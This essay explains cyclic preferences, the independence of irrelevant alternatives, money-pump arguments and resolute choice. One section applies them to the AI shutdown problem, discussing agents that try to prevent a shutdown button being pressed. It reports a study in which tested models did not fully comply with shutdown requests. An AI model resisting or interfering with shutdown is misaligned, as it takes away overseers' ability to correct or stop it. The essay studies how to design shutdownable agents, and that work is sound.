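# Money-pump arguments, cyclic preferences and choice from menus, with their bearing on agents that must accept shutdown

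## What are cyclic preferences, and what do they leave open about larger menus?

An agent, which may be a person, a committee or a computer program, has cyclic preferences when it prefers one option to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. On the standard view in decision theory, such preferences are irrational. The best-known argument for that view is the money pump, in which a trader leads the agent through a series of swaps until the agent has paid for something it could have kept for free. Each swap is a choice between two options. Cyclic preferences also leave open which option the agent would choose if all three were available at once.

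Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, gives an example of cyclic preferences using three cups of coffee. Cup A has one lump of sugar, cup B has two and cup C has three. The drinker has a sweet tooth but also wants to limit her sugar intake, so she prefers the sweeter cup when she can taste the difference and the one with less sugar when she can't. She can't taste a difference of one lump, so she prefers A to B and B to C, but she can taste a difference of two, so she prefers C to A.

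An agent's preferences can form a cycle when it weighs several considerations and different ones prevail in different comparisons. Edward's *Transitivity of preferences and well-known counterexamples* retells a case from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, who is comparing three flats. The smallest (40 m²) looks onto a garden and is five minutes from work. The middle one (70 m²) has a splendid view and an hour's commute. The largest (100 m²) faces a brick wall and has a half-hour commute. Thoma prefers the middle flat to the smallest for its size and view, the largest to the middle one for its size and commute, and the smallest to the largest for its commute and view. In each comparison, the preferred flat is better on two of the three criteria. If three voters replace the three criteria, the same pattern produces Condorcet's paradox, in which a group's majority preferences form a cycle although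 no single voter's preferences do.

### What pairwise preferences settle

A menu is the set of options available to the agent when it chooses. Curly brackets enclose its options, so {A, B} is the menu with only the first two cups. A pairwise preference is what the agent would choose from a menu of two options, and X ≻ Y means that it would choose X over Y. The coffee drinker's pairwise preferences are A ≻ B, B ≻ C and C ≻ A.

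Acyclicity requires that strict preferences contain no cycle of any length. Transitivity is a stronger requirement. It holds when X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z together imply X ≽ Z, where X ≽ Y means that X is at least as preferred as Y. Gustafsson illustrates the difference with a drinker who cares only about taste. She is indifferent between one lump of sugar (A) and two (B), and between two and three (C), but she prefers three to one. She has only one strict preference, so her preferences are acyclic. They still violate transitivity, because A ≽ B and B ≽ C, but not A ≽ C.

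Fully describing what an agent would do requires a choice function. *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2002) defines this as a function that assigns to every non-empty menu one option on that menu. Three cups make seven menus. Three of these hold a single cup, so there is nothing to decide, and another three are pairs, which the drinker's pairwise preferences settle. Her pairwise preferences do not settle the seventh menu, {A, B, C}, because three agents who share them could each take a different cup from it.

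A rule might fill in the missing entry. The usual candidate is to take an unbeaten option, which Gustafsson calls the Maximization Rule: an agent may choose X if and only if no available option Y is such that Y ≻ X. For the coffee drinker it gives this:

| Menu | Unbeaten options |
| --- | --- |
| {A, B} | A |
| {B, C} | B |
| {A, C} | C |
| {A, B, C} | none (C beats A, A beats B, B beats C) |

It makes no difference here whether a preference is a fact about choices from pairs or, as Gustafsson suggests, a disposition to rank two options in one's mind. If the drinker keeps her three mental rankings when she faces the full menu, she still ranks each cup below another.

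Sandmann (2023), in *Irrationality and Indecision*, describes a case in which the empty entry cannot be ignored. Sophie, a student choosing a major, prefers physics to philosophy, philosophy to political science, and political science to physics. She will choose only once, so nobody can lead her through a series of trades, and Sandmann therefore considers the usual worry about exploitation irrelevant to her. Yet whichever major she picks, she prefers another. She could compare just two majors and choose the winner, but each major wins one of the three pairings, so this method could justify any of them. If she then compares the winner with the remaining major, the remaining major always wins, so the result depends on which pair she compared first.

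A finite menu can lack an unbeaten option only if the agent's preferences over it contain a cycle. Suppose we start with any option and keep moving to one that beats it. Because the menu is finite, we must either reach an unbeaten option or return to one we have already visited, which completes a cycle. An agent with acyclic preferences therefore always has an unbeaten option, even if those preferences are not transitive. For example, the drinker who cares only about taste may take B or C from the full menu, since only A loses to anything. A cycle is also harmless if another option on the menu beats every member of it. If Sophie discovers mathematics and prefers it to all three of her subjects, she can choose it.

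### The independence of irrelevant alternatives

Whatever Sophie picks, she violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Under this principle, if an agent may not choose an option from a small menu, it may not choose that option from a larger menu that contains the small one. Gallow's *Escaping the Cycle* introduces IIA with an old restaurant story usually attributed to the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser. A man who can have steak or chicken asks for steak. The waiter mentions that there is also fish, and the man switches to chicken. If chicken was the wrong choice when the only alternative was steak, IIA implies that it is still wrong when fish is available.

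An agent with the coffee drinker's cycle cannot comply:

- If it chooses A from {A, B, C}, it violates IIA, because C ≻ A rules out A on {A, C}.
- If it chooses B, it violates IIA, because A ≻ B rules out B on {A, B}.
- If it chooses C, it violates IIA, because B ≻ C rules out C on {B, C}.

In most real situations, declining to choose does not avoid the problem, because going without coffee is another option on the menu. The argument does assume that the choice between A and C is part of the choice among all three, meaning that a verdict on the pair carries over to the full menu. Gallow calls such a smaller choice a subdecision of the larger one, and argues that specifying which choices qualify takes some care.

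The man in the restaurant need not have cyclic preferences. He may prefer steak to chicken, chicken to fish and steak to fish, yet choose something other than steak from the full menu. IIA therefore rules out more than cyclic preferences. Kalai and colleagues use a version for agents that always choose exactly one option. It requires that if the agent chooses an option from a menu, it still chooses that option when other options are removed. They note that this condition holds exactly when a single ranking, from best to worst, accounts for all the agent's choices.

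With three options, there are 24 choice functions, because the choice from each of the three pairs can go two ways and the choice from the full menu can go three. Six of them satisfy IIA, one for each ranking of the three options. Twelve resemble the man in the restaurant, with acyclic pairwise preferences but a choice from the full menu that contradicts them. The remaining six have cyclic pairwise preferences, so they violate IIA whatever is chosen from the full menu.

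A violation is not always foolish. Kalai and colleagues discuss an example from Luce and Raiffa's 1957 book in which a customer chooses chicken when the menu has only steak and chicken, but steak when it also has frog's legs. One explanation, from the economist Amartya Sen, is that the customer learns something about the other dishes from seeing frog's legs on the menu. Such preferences are menu-dependent, meaning the agent's ranking of two options changes with what else is available.

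IIA is easily confused with the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which concerns lotteries. Roughly, that axiom requires that an agent's preference between two prospects stay the same when someone mixes the same chance of a third prospect into both. Gustafsson gives the example of a person who prefers $1 million for certain to a one-in-two chance of $3 million, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. This person violates the axiom, because the second pair is the first with a one-in-three chance of getting nothing mixed into each side. But no option has been added to a menu, and the person could still satisfy IIA by ranking all four lotteries in one list and always choosing the highest one available. The coffee drinker's problem involves no chances. Other authors use the name IIA for different principles, and Gallow points to one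 that is logically independent of the principle in the restaurant story.

### Cycles, indifference and gaps

An agent may lack a strict preference between two options without having cyclic preferences. It is indifferent between X and Y when X ≽ Y and Y ≽ X both hold, and it has a preferential gap between them when neither holds. Gustafsson's example of a gap is a person who cannot compare an apple with an orange. She neither prefers one to the other nor regards them as equally good.

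A gap between the apple and the orange makes her preferences incomplete. Her choices from {apple, orange} alone don't distinguish a gap from indifference, since she might take either fruit in both cases. The difference shows when one option gets slightly worse. If she were indifferent, charging her a penny for the apple would lead her to choose the orange. If she has a gap, she might still take either fruit after some small charges.

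Indifference and gaps both need only two options, where a cycle needs at least three (given the usual definition of strict preference, an agent cannot prefer X to Y and also Y to X). They also differ from cycles in what they leave an agent to choose from:

| Relation among the options | Fewest options needed | Options at least as preferred as every other | Unbeaten options |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
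| Indifference throughout | 2 | all | all |
| Gaps throughout | 2 | none | all |
| Strict cycle | 3 | none | none |

An agent with gaps will therefore have something to choose if it follows the rule "take an unbeaten option". Sandmann adds that the agent would still need some other reason to justify the particular option it picked. An agent with cyclic preferences has a preference between every pair of options, and together those preferences rule out every option on the menu.

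### The shutdown problem

All this bears on a problem in the design of artificial agents. Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, describes it as the problem of designing agents that

1. shut down when someone presses a shutdown button,
2. do not try to prevent anyone from pressing the button, or try to bring it about that someone does,
3. otherwise pursue their goals competently.

Nate Soares and colleagues had posed the problem more broadly in 2015. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) recounts that they wanted a corrigible agent, one that accepts correction by its operators. This included not deceiving its programmers and tending to repair broken safety measures. Current systems usually stop when told to, but not always. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted shutdown requests into recorded tasks and tested seven models on them, and none complied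 fully in every scenario.

Thornley proves theorems that use an agent's preferences to predict when it will interfere with the button. Under the theorems' conditions, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to keep it unpressed. One condition is that the agent's preference between two lotteries does not depend on what else is on the menu. Thorstad lists this condition alongside transitivity among the argument's assumptions. It differs from IIA, which restricts what the agent may choose rather than how it ranks options. The coffee drinker can satisfy the condition by ranking the cups the same way on every menu, but she still violates transitivity, so results that assume transitivity do not cover agents with preferences like hers.

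A shutdown requirement might produce such an agent. A natural way to write the requirement is as a rule that overrides the agent's other aims in some choices but not others, and the resulting preferences may not fit into one ranking. The coffee drinker's rule about taste has this form, and it gives her cyclic preferences.

Kalai and colleagues describe an override that violates IIA without producing a cycle. A person chooses the most moral option available unless it would hurt her too much, in which case she ignores morality and chooses whatever suits her best. Suppose she can keep all her money, give away a tenth of it, or give away all of it, which would ruin her. In pairwise choices, she prefers giving a tenth to keeping it all, and prefers either of these to ruin. When all three options are on the menu, the most moral one is ruinous, so she keeps all her money, even though she would give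 away a tenth if the ruinous option were removed.

With some overrides, a single ranking still accounts for all of a person's choices. Kalai and colleagues give the example of someone who drops morality only when even the most moral option available falls short of some moral standard. The condition that triggers the override makes the difference, so the effect of a shutdown requirement depends on how its designers write it.

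Two questions follow. The first is whether the money-pump argument, whose standard versions offer two options at a time, still counts against an agent with cyclic preferences that chooses from larger menus. The second is whether a requirement to accept shutdown gives an artificial agent cyclic preferences and, if so, whether dividing its decision into smaller ones removes them.

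## How does a money pump work on an agent that looks ahead, and can a plan stop it?

The earliest money-pump example concerns an academic job. *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, 1955) credits it to Norman Dalkey of the Rand Corporation. A department head offers Mr. S. three posts: a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). Mr. S. prefers A to B because the higher rank is worth more to him than $500 in salary, and B to C for the same reason. But he prefers C to A because the $1,000 difference in salary matters more to him than the difference in rank.

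The department head sees a chance to profit. Mr. S. starts with C and pays $25 to move to B, then another $25 to move from B to A. The department head then realises that Mr. S. prefers C to A, and offers him that move for another $25. Accepting would put Mr. S. back in C, the assistant professorship, with $75 less than he started with.

Davidson and colleagues mainly complained that Mr. S., like Sophie with her three majors, has no rational choice among the three posts. They may not have meant his story as an argument about exploitation. *Money-Pump Arguments* mentions a reading on which the story only illustrates the regret he would feel after any choice. The name "money pump" came ten years later, in work by Edwards, Lindman and Phillips.

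Mr. S. could not foresee his loss, but in the modern version the agent must know every offer in advance. A swindler can cheat a sensible person by knowing more than she does, so a loss counts against the agent's preferences only if the agent could foresee it.

### Foresight and backward induction

The philosopher Frederic Schick objected in 1986 that an agent who knows what is coming can stop the pump. Suppose the department head tells Mr. S. at the start that he will make up to three offers at $25 each, and that a refusal ends the offers. Mr. S. can then use backward induction. He works out what he would do at the last choice, takes that as given when he considers the choice before it, and works back to the first offer in the same way.

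If he reached the last offer, he would hold A and would pay $25 to swap it for C. So accepting the offer before that, to move from B to A, would leave him with C and $75 out of pocket. Refusing it would leave him with B and only $25 out of pocket, which he prefers, so he would refuse. At the start, he is therefore deciding whether to pay $25 to move from C to B and stop there. He does, and since he prefers his new post to the old one even after paying, nobody has exploited him.

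Foresight does not stop every pump, however. In 2000, the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz described one with a more persistent exploiter in *Money Pump with Foresight*. The agent starts with A. The exploiter can offer to swap A for C, C for B, and B for A−, where A− is A minus a small payment. He makes three offers in all, and whenever the agent refuses one, he repeats it. What the agent ends up with depends only on how many offers it accepts:

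| Offers accepted | Final holding |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | A |
| 1 | C |
| 2 | B |
| 3 | A− |

The agent prefers each row of this table to the one above it, and it also prefers A to A−. It will therefore accept the last offer, whatever it holds by then. If it accepted the first offer, then at the middle one it is choosing between three acceptances in total and two, which means between A− and B, and it accepts. If it refused the first offer, it is choosing between B and C at the middle one, and again it accepts. At the first offer, it is therefore choosing between A− and B, so it accepts. It accepts all three offers and ends up with A−, having paid for A when it could have kept A by refusing them all.

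This argument has a gap. To decide about the first offer, the agent must predict what it would do after refusing, and according to backward induction refusing is irrational. An agent that had just done something irrational might have reason to doubt its later choices. *Money-Pump Arguments* shows how such doubts can block the pump. Suppose the agent expects that if it accepted the first offer, it would then blunder and end up with C, whereas refusing would get it B. It prefers B to C, so it rationally refuses. Its prediction is consistent, because it foresees blunders only after an irrational choice.

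### Paying at the start

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, closed the gap by letting the agent pay at the very beginning. Here is their pump with Mr. S. as the victim. This time he starts with the full professorship, and the department head announces the following offers in advance:

| Node | Offer | If he accepts | If he refuses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
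| 1 | Pay $25 to keep A, with no more offers | A− | Go to node 2 |
| 2 | Swap A for B, with no more offers | B | Go to node 3 |
| 3 | Swap A for C | C | A |

Mr. S. can keep the full professorship (A) for nothing by refusing three times. But at node 3 he would take C, because he prefers C to A. His choice at node 2 is therefore between B and C, and he would take B. His choice at node 1 is then between B, the associate professorship, and A−, the full professorship minus $25. He prefers A−, so he pays $25 to keep a post he already had.

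Every choice that backward induction recommends in this pump ends the sequence, so Gustafsson and Rabinowicz avoid the worry about trusting oneself after a mistake. They argue by contradiction. Suppose that refusing at node 1 is rational. Mr. S. then reaches node 2 without having made a mistake, so he is still rational and still trusts himself. Now suppose that refusing at node 2 is rational too. He would expect to take C at node 3, so he would be turning down B for C, though he prefers B. Refusing at node 2 is therefore not rational, and he would take B there. But then refusing at node 1 gets him B when he could have had A−, which he prefers, so refusing at node 1 is irrational, contrary to the first supposition.

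The same design works on longer cycles. The exploiter first asks for a payment to keep the agent's current option, then offers the remaining options in the order of the cycle. He can extract more money by repeating the cycle. In one version, he first offers to let the agent keep A for $1,000,000.02. Each time the agent refuses, he offers the next option for a cent less: B, then C, then A again, and so on down to nothing. The agent would have to refuse about a hundred million offers to keep A for free. If it always prefers A to B, B to C and C to A when the preferred option costs one cent more, backward induction leads it to accept the first offer.

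Mr. S. could hardly keep such preferences when the price is 200 times his salary, but the argument doesn't require him to, because Gustafsson holds that any payment for something the agent could have kept is enough to show a fault. Gustafsson (2024) restates the $25 kind of pump in *The Foresight Response to Money Pumps Refuted in Words of One Syllable*, and remarks that the reply to Schick is not yet widely accepted.

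### What the argument assumes

At each node, Mr. S. in effect chooses between two outcomes: A− or B, then B or C, then C or A. His pairwise preferences settle all three choices, and he never has to pick from {A, B, C}. (Pumps that open with a three-option menu need separate treatment.) To get from his preferences to the payment, the argument assumes that:

1. His preferences form a cycle and do not change along the way.
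2. Some payment is small enough that he still prefers A to B after making it.
3. He knows every offer from the start.
4. A, A−, B and C describe everything he cares about, so it makes no difference to him how he came to hold a post.
5. At each node, he makes the move that leads to the outcome he prefers, and disregards outcomes he can no longer reach.
6. At any node he can reach without an irrational choice, he is rational and trusts himself to be rational at other such nodes.

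Concluding from the payment that his preferences are irrational requires further principles, which *Money-Pump Arguments* sets out. A rational agent that knows the set-up does not pay for what it could keep by walking away. If an agent with rational beliefs and preferences makes an irrational sequence of choices, at least one of those choices is irrational. Each of Mr. S.'s choices seems rational given his preferences, so the fault must lie in the preferences. And if preferences force an agent into irrationality in one possible situation, they are irrational in every situation, so it doesn't matter that most people will never meet this department head. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's joint paper is more cautious and leaves open whether being exploitable shows that cyclic preferences are irrational.

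Davidson and colleagues already saw that changing preferences would be a problem for the argument. Mr. S. chooses at different times, and each choice might come from an orderly ranking that he held only for a moment. They therefore suggest treating a preference as a disposition that lasts over a period, with choices as evidence for it. If Mr. S. had changed his mind about A and C partway through, they would no longer call him irrational.

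The second assumption fails if no payment is small enough. Gustafsson generally answers that anyone who prefers A to B must prefer it by some margin, and a small enough payment should fit within that margin. But money comes in whole cents, and the margin might be worth less than one. The exploiter can then ask the agent to accept a small chance of paying, such as a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a cent. He makes money only occasionally but risks nothing. To escape this version, the agent would have to let even the tiniest chance of a loss outweigh its preference for A over B.

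The fourth assumption is harder to defend. The blog post *On Money-Pump Arguments* gives the example of someone who pays $1 to move from one city to another, then $1 to move back, and does this a thousand times. She looks like the victim of a money pump if she cares only about which city she is in, but perhaps she wants to travel between them. In the same way, Mr. S. might prefer B to A− if A− means paying for a post he could have had for free.

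Gustafsson replies that without some limit on such redescriptions, no sequence of choices could count as irrational. On his rule, two outcomes are the same if rationality requires indifference between them. The traveller's journey can therefore make two outcomes different, since liking journeys is not irrational. The rule excludes Mr. S.'s redescription only if it is irrational to care about having missed a free option, which needs further argument.

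Another objection is that Mr. S. never really had the option of keeping A for free. At node 1, he can't make his later self turn down C, so he can only be sure of A by paying $25. Gustafsson accepts that paying is reasonable in his position. But his cyclic preferences are the reason he can't rely on his later self, and the argument is against those preferences.

The philosopher Brian Hedden defends such agents by comparing them to the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two people each choose rationally and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. He argues that if the two players are not irrational, neither is one person acting at two different times. Gustafsson answers that the players fail to cooperate because they want different things. Mr. S. has the same preferences at node 3 as at node 1, and he knows what he did earlier, so he should be able to coordinate with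 himself.

Tom Dougherty designed a pump that doesn't rely on backward induction. The agent starts with one unit each of A, B and C. It can swap a unit of A for one of C, a unit of C for one of B, and, for a small fee, a unit of B for one of A. The agent prefers to make each swap whatever it does about the others, and after all three it has what it started with, minus the fee. The pump requires goods that come in interchangeable units, and the agent's preference for an extra unit must not depend on how many it already has. It therefore wouldn't work on Mr. S., who can't hold three professorships at once. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz add that one choice might still affect how rationally the agent makes the next.

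### Separability and resolute choice

Most objections to money pumps are to the fifth assumption, which includes a principle called decision-tree separability. Under this principle, what is rational at a node depends only on the parts of the tree that the agent can still reach. At node 3, Mr. S. can have A or C. Under separability, the fact that he has already turned down A− and B has no bearing on what he should do.

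Separability allows Mr. S. to remember every offer he has refused. It only denies that those refusals give him a reason to choose A over C. Gustafsson made this point in a forum discussion of a pump for incomplete preferences. In that pump, the agent could have had a better option earlier, but once that option is gone, it gives the agent no reason to reject one that remains.

*On Money-Pump Arguments* rejects separability on the basis of updateless decision-making. An updateless agent chooses the policy that does best across all the situations it might have faced, then follows that policy in the situation it meets. It therefore gives weight to branches of the tree that it can no longer reach. The post also notes that Gustafsson's replies about foresight and planning depend on separability, so they will not persuade anyone who has given it up.

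The best-known alternative is resolute choice, which the philosopher Edward McClennen defended. A resolute agent makes a plan at the start and keeps to it, even when it would have chosen differently without one. Mr. S. could resolve to refuse all three offers. At node 3 he would then keep A, although he prefers C, and the department head would get nothing.

Mr. S. could also avoid paying by planning to end up with B or C. But every plan that saves him the $25 requires him to go against a strict preference at some node:

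| Planned outcome | Choice against a strict preference | Payment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | At node 3, he keeps A although he prefers C | None |
| C | At node 2, he passes up B to get C, although he prefers B | None |
| B | At node 1, he passes up A− to get B, although he prefers A− | None |
| A− | None | $25 |

An agent whose preferences are incomplete can often avoid this cost, because its plan may only have to break a tie.

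Mr. S. must also decide which plan to make. He can rule out A−, since A is the same post without the payment. But he prefers the plan for C to the plan for A, B to C, and A to B. The department head's offers gave him only two outcomes to compare at each node. Planning returns him to a choice among A, B and C, which his pairwise preferences do not settle. An updateless agent with his preferences has the same difficulty, because no policy is best.

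Arif Ahmed's rule of self-regulation also looks at the whole tree. Roughly, the agent avoids any move that might lead, through choices it considers permissible, to an outcome it would not have chosen from a list of all the available outcomes. Mr. S. would not choose A− from a list that includes A, so he refuses to pay at node 1. Gustafsson objects that the proof by contradiction still applies to Mr. S., who can expect to end up with B even though he prefers A− to B. Ahmed replies that even if this makes the agent irrational, it has still avoided exploitation. Gustafsson considers this irrelevant, because he is asking whether cyclic preferences are rational.

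### Gustafsson's case against keeping to a plan

As *McClennen on Resolute Choice* explains, McClennen wanted an agent to be able to defend a plan both when making it and when carrying it out. He did not think that having made the plan was enough to bind the agent. His defence is that planning lets a person coordinate with himself over time, which saves resources he values on both occasions. Mr. S. values his $25 at both node 1 and node 3, but by node 3 he has already saved it. If he then takes C, he gets the post he prefers and still pays nothing.

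The philosopher David Gauthier offered a related defence, in which the agent compares carrying out its plan with what would have happened if it had never made one. Without a plan, Mr. S. would have paid for A, so keeping A for free is an improvement. Gustafsson objects that this comparison no longer matters at node 3, where the alternative to A is C. He considers it irrational to choose A while preferring C, because an agent's preferences are supposed to include everything the agent cares about.

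That objection assumes that a rational agent follows its preferences at each moment, which a defender of resolute choice can reject. In *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, Andreou asks whether it can be rational to follow a beneficial way of deliberating that sometimes leads the agent to choose against its preferences. Gustafsson's position is stronger against attempts to keep the plan without ever choosing against preference.

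Mr. S. could change his preferences when he makes the plan, so that he prefers A to C. He would then keep his money, but he would no longer have cyclic preferences. Gustafsson argues that if Mr. S. has to give up his cyclic preferences to escape the pump, the money-pump argument has succeeded.

He could also make himself unable to break the plan, as Odysseus did when he had himself tied to the mast. But the department head's tree doesn't contain that option. If we add it, we can also make it so costly that Mr. S. would rather not bind himself, and then the original pump works on him again. The same reply applies if he can choose to change his preferences. Gustafsson also doubts that making a plan takes away a person's ability to depart from it.

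Perhaps Mr. S. cares about keeping to his plans. At node 3 he would then be choosing between A with the plan kept and C with the plan broken, and he might prefer the first. Some writers treat this as a second-order preference, a preference about which preferences to act on, but Gustafsson thinks it belongs with the rest of what Mr. S. cares about. It is hard to say why he should care about keeping to the plan. He made it to avoid paying $25, and he no longer risks paying that. Even when he made the plan, he preferred C to A. Gustafsson therefore regards a concern for the plan itself as irrational. A concern about having missed a free option is also irrational, because by then the loss is a sunk cost.

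In an example from the economist Mark Machina, the past does seem to matter. A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than simply pick one. The coin comes up for Abigail. The mother now prefers to give Abigail the treat, and it seems rational for her to be guided by a toss that is already over. Gustafsson explains her preference as a concern for fairness. Giving Abigail the treat after a fair toss is a different outcome from just giving it to her, so the mother can reach the same decision by looking only at the outcomes still open to her. This seems right about the mother, but it doesn't help Mr. S., because his plan has nothing comparable to fairness behind it.

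The mildest form of resolute choice is to follow a plan unless one prefers to deviate from it. This doesn't help Mr. S. either, because he prefers to deviate at node 3.

### Building an agent that keeps its plans

People who design artificial agents may not need to settle whether resolute choice is rational. *There are no coherence theorems*, an essay on the use of these arguments in AI safety, distinguishes two conclusions that people draw from money pumps. Philosophers usually conclude that rationality requires an agent's preferences to satisfy some condition, while writers on AI safety predict that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will satisfy it. That prediction could be false if an agent can be irrational in the philosophers' sense and still keep its money.

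Thornley uses the name constructive decision theory for the study of how we want artificial agents to behave and how to get them to do so. As part of that project, Thornley (2025) argues in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* that what matters is whether an agent can make a plan and keep to it, which it obviously can, and that it matters little whether such resolute choice is irrational. If designers can train agents to do this, the threat of money pumps gives the agents no reason to change their preferences in advance. Thornley is defending incomplete preferences, but the point about what an agent can do also applies to cyclic ones. Gustafsson, in the same forum discussion, saw no reason why it should be more acceptable for an artificial agent than for anyone else to let lost options affect its choices. This objection concerns rationality and doesn't show that nobody could build such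 an agent.

Thornley also defines preference by what an agent reliably chooses from a pair. This definition needs some care when applied to a resolute agent with cyclic preferences. Mr. S. takes C when someone simply offers him A or C, but he keeps A at node 3. Someone who watched only node 3 would conclude that he prefers A to C. We have to look at the choices he makes when he has no plan to keep to tell that his preferences are cyclic, and we also need to know his plans to predict what he will do.

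*There are no coherence theorems* proposes a policy for agents with incomplete preferences. Once an agent has turned down an option, it never chooses anything it likes less than that option. The policy also works for Mr. S. in the $25 pump. After he refuses A−, he may not take B, because he prefers A− to B. After he refuses B, he may not take C, because he prefers B to C. He therefore keeps A and pays nothing.

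The essay includes a proof that an agent following this policy never has to act against its preferences. The proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, and Mr. S.'s are not. He saves his $25, but at node 3 he has to turn down C, which he prefers to A. Designers who wanted an agent with his preferences to resist the pump would therefore have to train it to keep to its plans even when it strictly prefers to break them.

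## Does the argument still hold when all the options are on one menu?

In the $25 pump, Mr. S. compares only two outcomes at a time. Suppose the department head offers him four contracts at once, for A, B, C and A−, and asks him to sign one. Mr. S. need never sign A−, the full professorship minus $25, because the full professorship is also on offer. He may find it hard to choose among the other three, but he pays nothing whichever he signs. If an agent usually sees all its options at once, a cycle in its pairwise preferences might never cost it any money.

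A defender of cyclic preferences can add that the agent may choose among A, B and C however it likes, even by tossing a coin, as long as it never picks A− when A is available. The money pump would then be a reason to avoid traders who split one decision into several, but not a reason to have different preferences.

But an agent that excludes A− from the full menu may still end up with it. *Money-Pump Arguments* considers an agent that surveys every outcome it could reach, picks an acceptable one and starts towards it without checking whether it will later change course. Suppose Mr. S. chooses this way and holds A, and the department head will offer to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A−. Mr. S. rules out only A− and decides to aim for B, so he accepts the first two swaps. By the third, he can no longer get A, and he chooses A− over B.

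The defender can reply that the department head has again split the decision into pairs, and that Mr. S. should have looked ahead or kept to his plan. An argument that answers this objection directly would have to show what is wrong with Mr. S.'s choice when he faces all the options together.

### A single choice from three

Gustafsson proposed such an argument in 2013. His later book traces the idea to the economist Gordon Tullock, who published it in 1964. As Levy recounts in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* (2014), the argument drops the series of swaps and has Mr. S. choose once from {A, B, C}. It can be put in four steps:

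1. Mr. S. prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.
2. He has to take one of the three.
3. Whichever he takes, he prefers another that he could have taken.
4. It is irrational to take an option while preferring another that is available.

His preferences therefore force him to choose irrationally. Because he chooses only once, he has no later offers to foresee and no plan to keep, so the objections from foresight and from resolute choice do not apply. On this view, the loss of money was only a vivid illustration of what is wrong with his preferences.

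Levy compares this with a remark by the philosopher David Lewis about Dutch books, which are sets of bets that a person with incoherent beliefs would accept even though together they are certain to lose money. Lewis thought that anyone who would accept such bets must hold two contradictory opinions about the value of the same transaction. He did not think the danger was meeting a cunning bookmaker, since there are few of them and one can refuse their bets.

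But the third step doesn't follow from the first two unless Mr. S.'s pairwise preferences still hold when he faces all three options. Gustafsson had considered a related worry, based on the economist Kenneth Arrow's practice of defining preference by choices from pairs. Gustafsson answered that we only need to know that Mr. S. would take some option from the full menu, not which one. Levy replies that forcing Mr. S. to take an option doesn't show that he would prefer another option to the one he takes.

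Levy illustrates the gap with Maurice, a traveller invented by the philosopher John Broome. Maurice prefers Rome to mountaineering, mountaineering to staying at home, and staying at home to Rome. He thinks it cowardly to stay at home when he could go mountaineering, but cultured to go to Rome instead. Offered all three, he can happily choose Rome, even though he would rather stay at home if those were the only two options, because staying at home would now mean turning down mountaineering.

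Levy first identifies the missing premise as the weak axiom of revealed preference, under which an agent that has ever chosen X over Y may not choose Y when X is available. He then notes that a weaker principle would be enough, namely IIA as introduced in the restaurant story. Gustafsson's argument therefore works against an agent that accepts IIA, but an agent that rejects it can take A from the full menu and deny that C is preferable there.

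Some agents with cyclic preferences can't honestly make that denial. The coffee drinker who ranks cups by taste and sugar has no reason to compare A and C differently because B is also on the tray. If she keeps all three rankings in mind, the third step is true of her. Levy objects that having cyclic preferences doesn't by itself put an agent in her position. He argues that an agent could have them and still make a satisfactory choice from three options, so the argument hasn't identified what is wrong with them. He doesn't try to show that such preferences are rational.

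In *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic*, Piper (2014) objects more radically that a single choice can't involve a cycle. If Mr. S. chooses once from A, B and C, the option he takes is the one he most prefers, and nothing else about that choice could show that he preferred another. If he did prefer another, he must have shown it on an earlier occasion. The argument then involves several choices, and memory and planning become relevant again.

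This objection depends on the theory of revealed preference, on which an agent's preferences are what its choices reveal. Piper criticises that theory elsewhere, but attributes it to Davidson and colleagues and holds that Gustafsson would need to replace it. Davidson and colleagues' own suggestion that preferences are lasting dispositions seems to be a workable replacement. A glass can be fragile before anyone drops it, and Mr. S. can likewise be disposed to take C from {A, C} while he is looking at all three contracts. He can therefore have all three pairwise preferences at once, but it remains open whether they apply to the full menu.

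The fourth step is also open to question. If every choice from {A, B, C} is irrational, Mr. S. faces a dilemma with no permissible option. Some philosophers think people can face such dilemmas in ethics through no fault of their own, for example when two promises turn out to conflict. If rational agents could face such dilemmas too, Mr. S.'s dilemma would not show that his preferences were irrational. Gustafsson's principle that rational preferences never force an agent into irrationality rules this out, but a defender of cyclic preferences may not accept the principle.

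Such a defender may not accept the fourth step. Someone who thinks cyclic preferences can be rational will probably also think that an agent can sometimes rationally take an option while preferring another, since on some menus a cycle leaves it no alternative. Insisting that this is always irrational comes close to assuming the conclusion. A better argument would start from something both sides accept, such as that getting an assistant professorship and losing $25 is worse than getting the same professorship for free.

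### Withdrawing the third option

In the following pump, the department head puts A, B and C on the desk and lets Mr. S. pick one by any method he likes. The department head then withdraws one of the other two and offers, for $25, to swap Mr. S.'s pick for the one that remains. Mr. S. knows all this in advance.

| First pick | Option withdrawn | Swap offered for $25 | Result | What he could have had for free |
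| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | B | C | C− | C |
| B | C | A | A− | A |
| C | A | B | B− | B |

If Mr. S. picks A, for instance, he can then keep A or pay to move to C. He prefers C− to A, so he pays. He could have had C for free by picking it at the start and refusing the swap that followed.

Looking ahead doesn't help him. He can work out that picking A leads to C−, picking B leads to A−, and picking C leads to B−, so he is choosing among three posts with $25 taken off each. He pays the $25 whether he picks by a rule, by context or by tossing a coin. The argument rests only on comparing the post he ends up with to the same post without the payment, so it doesn't depend on the claim that he should have preferred another option on the full menu.

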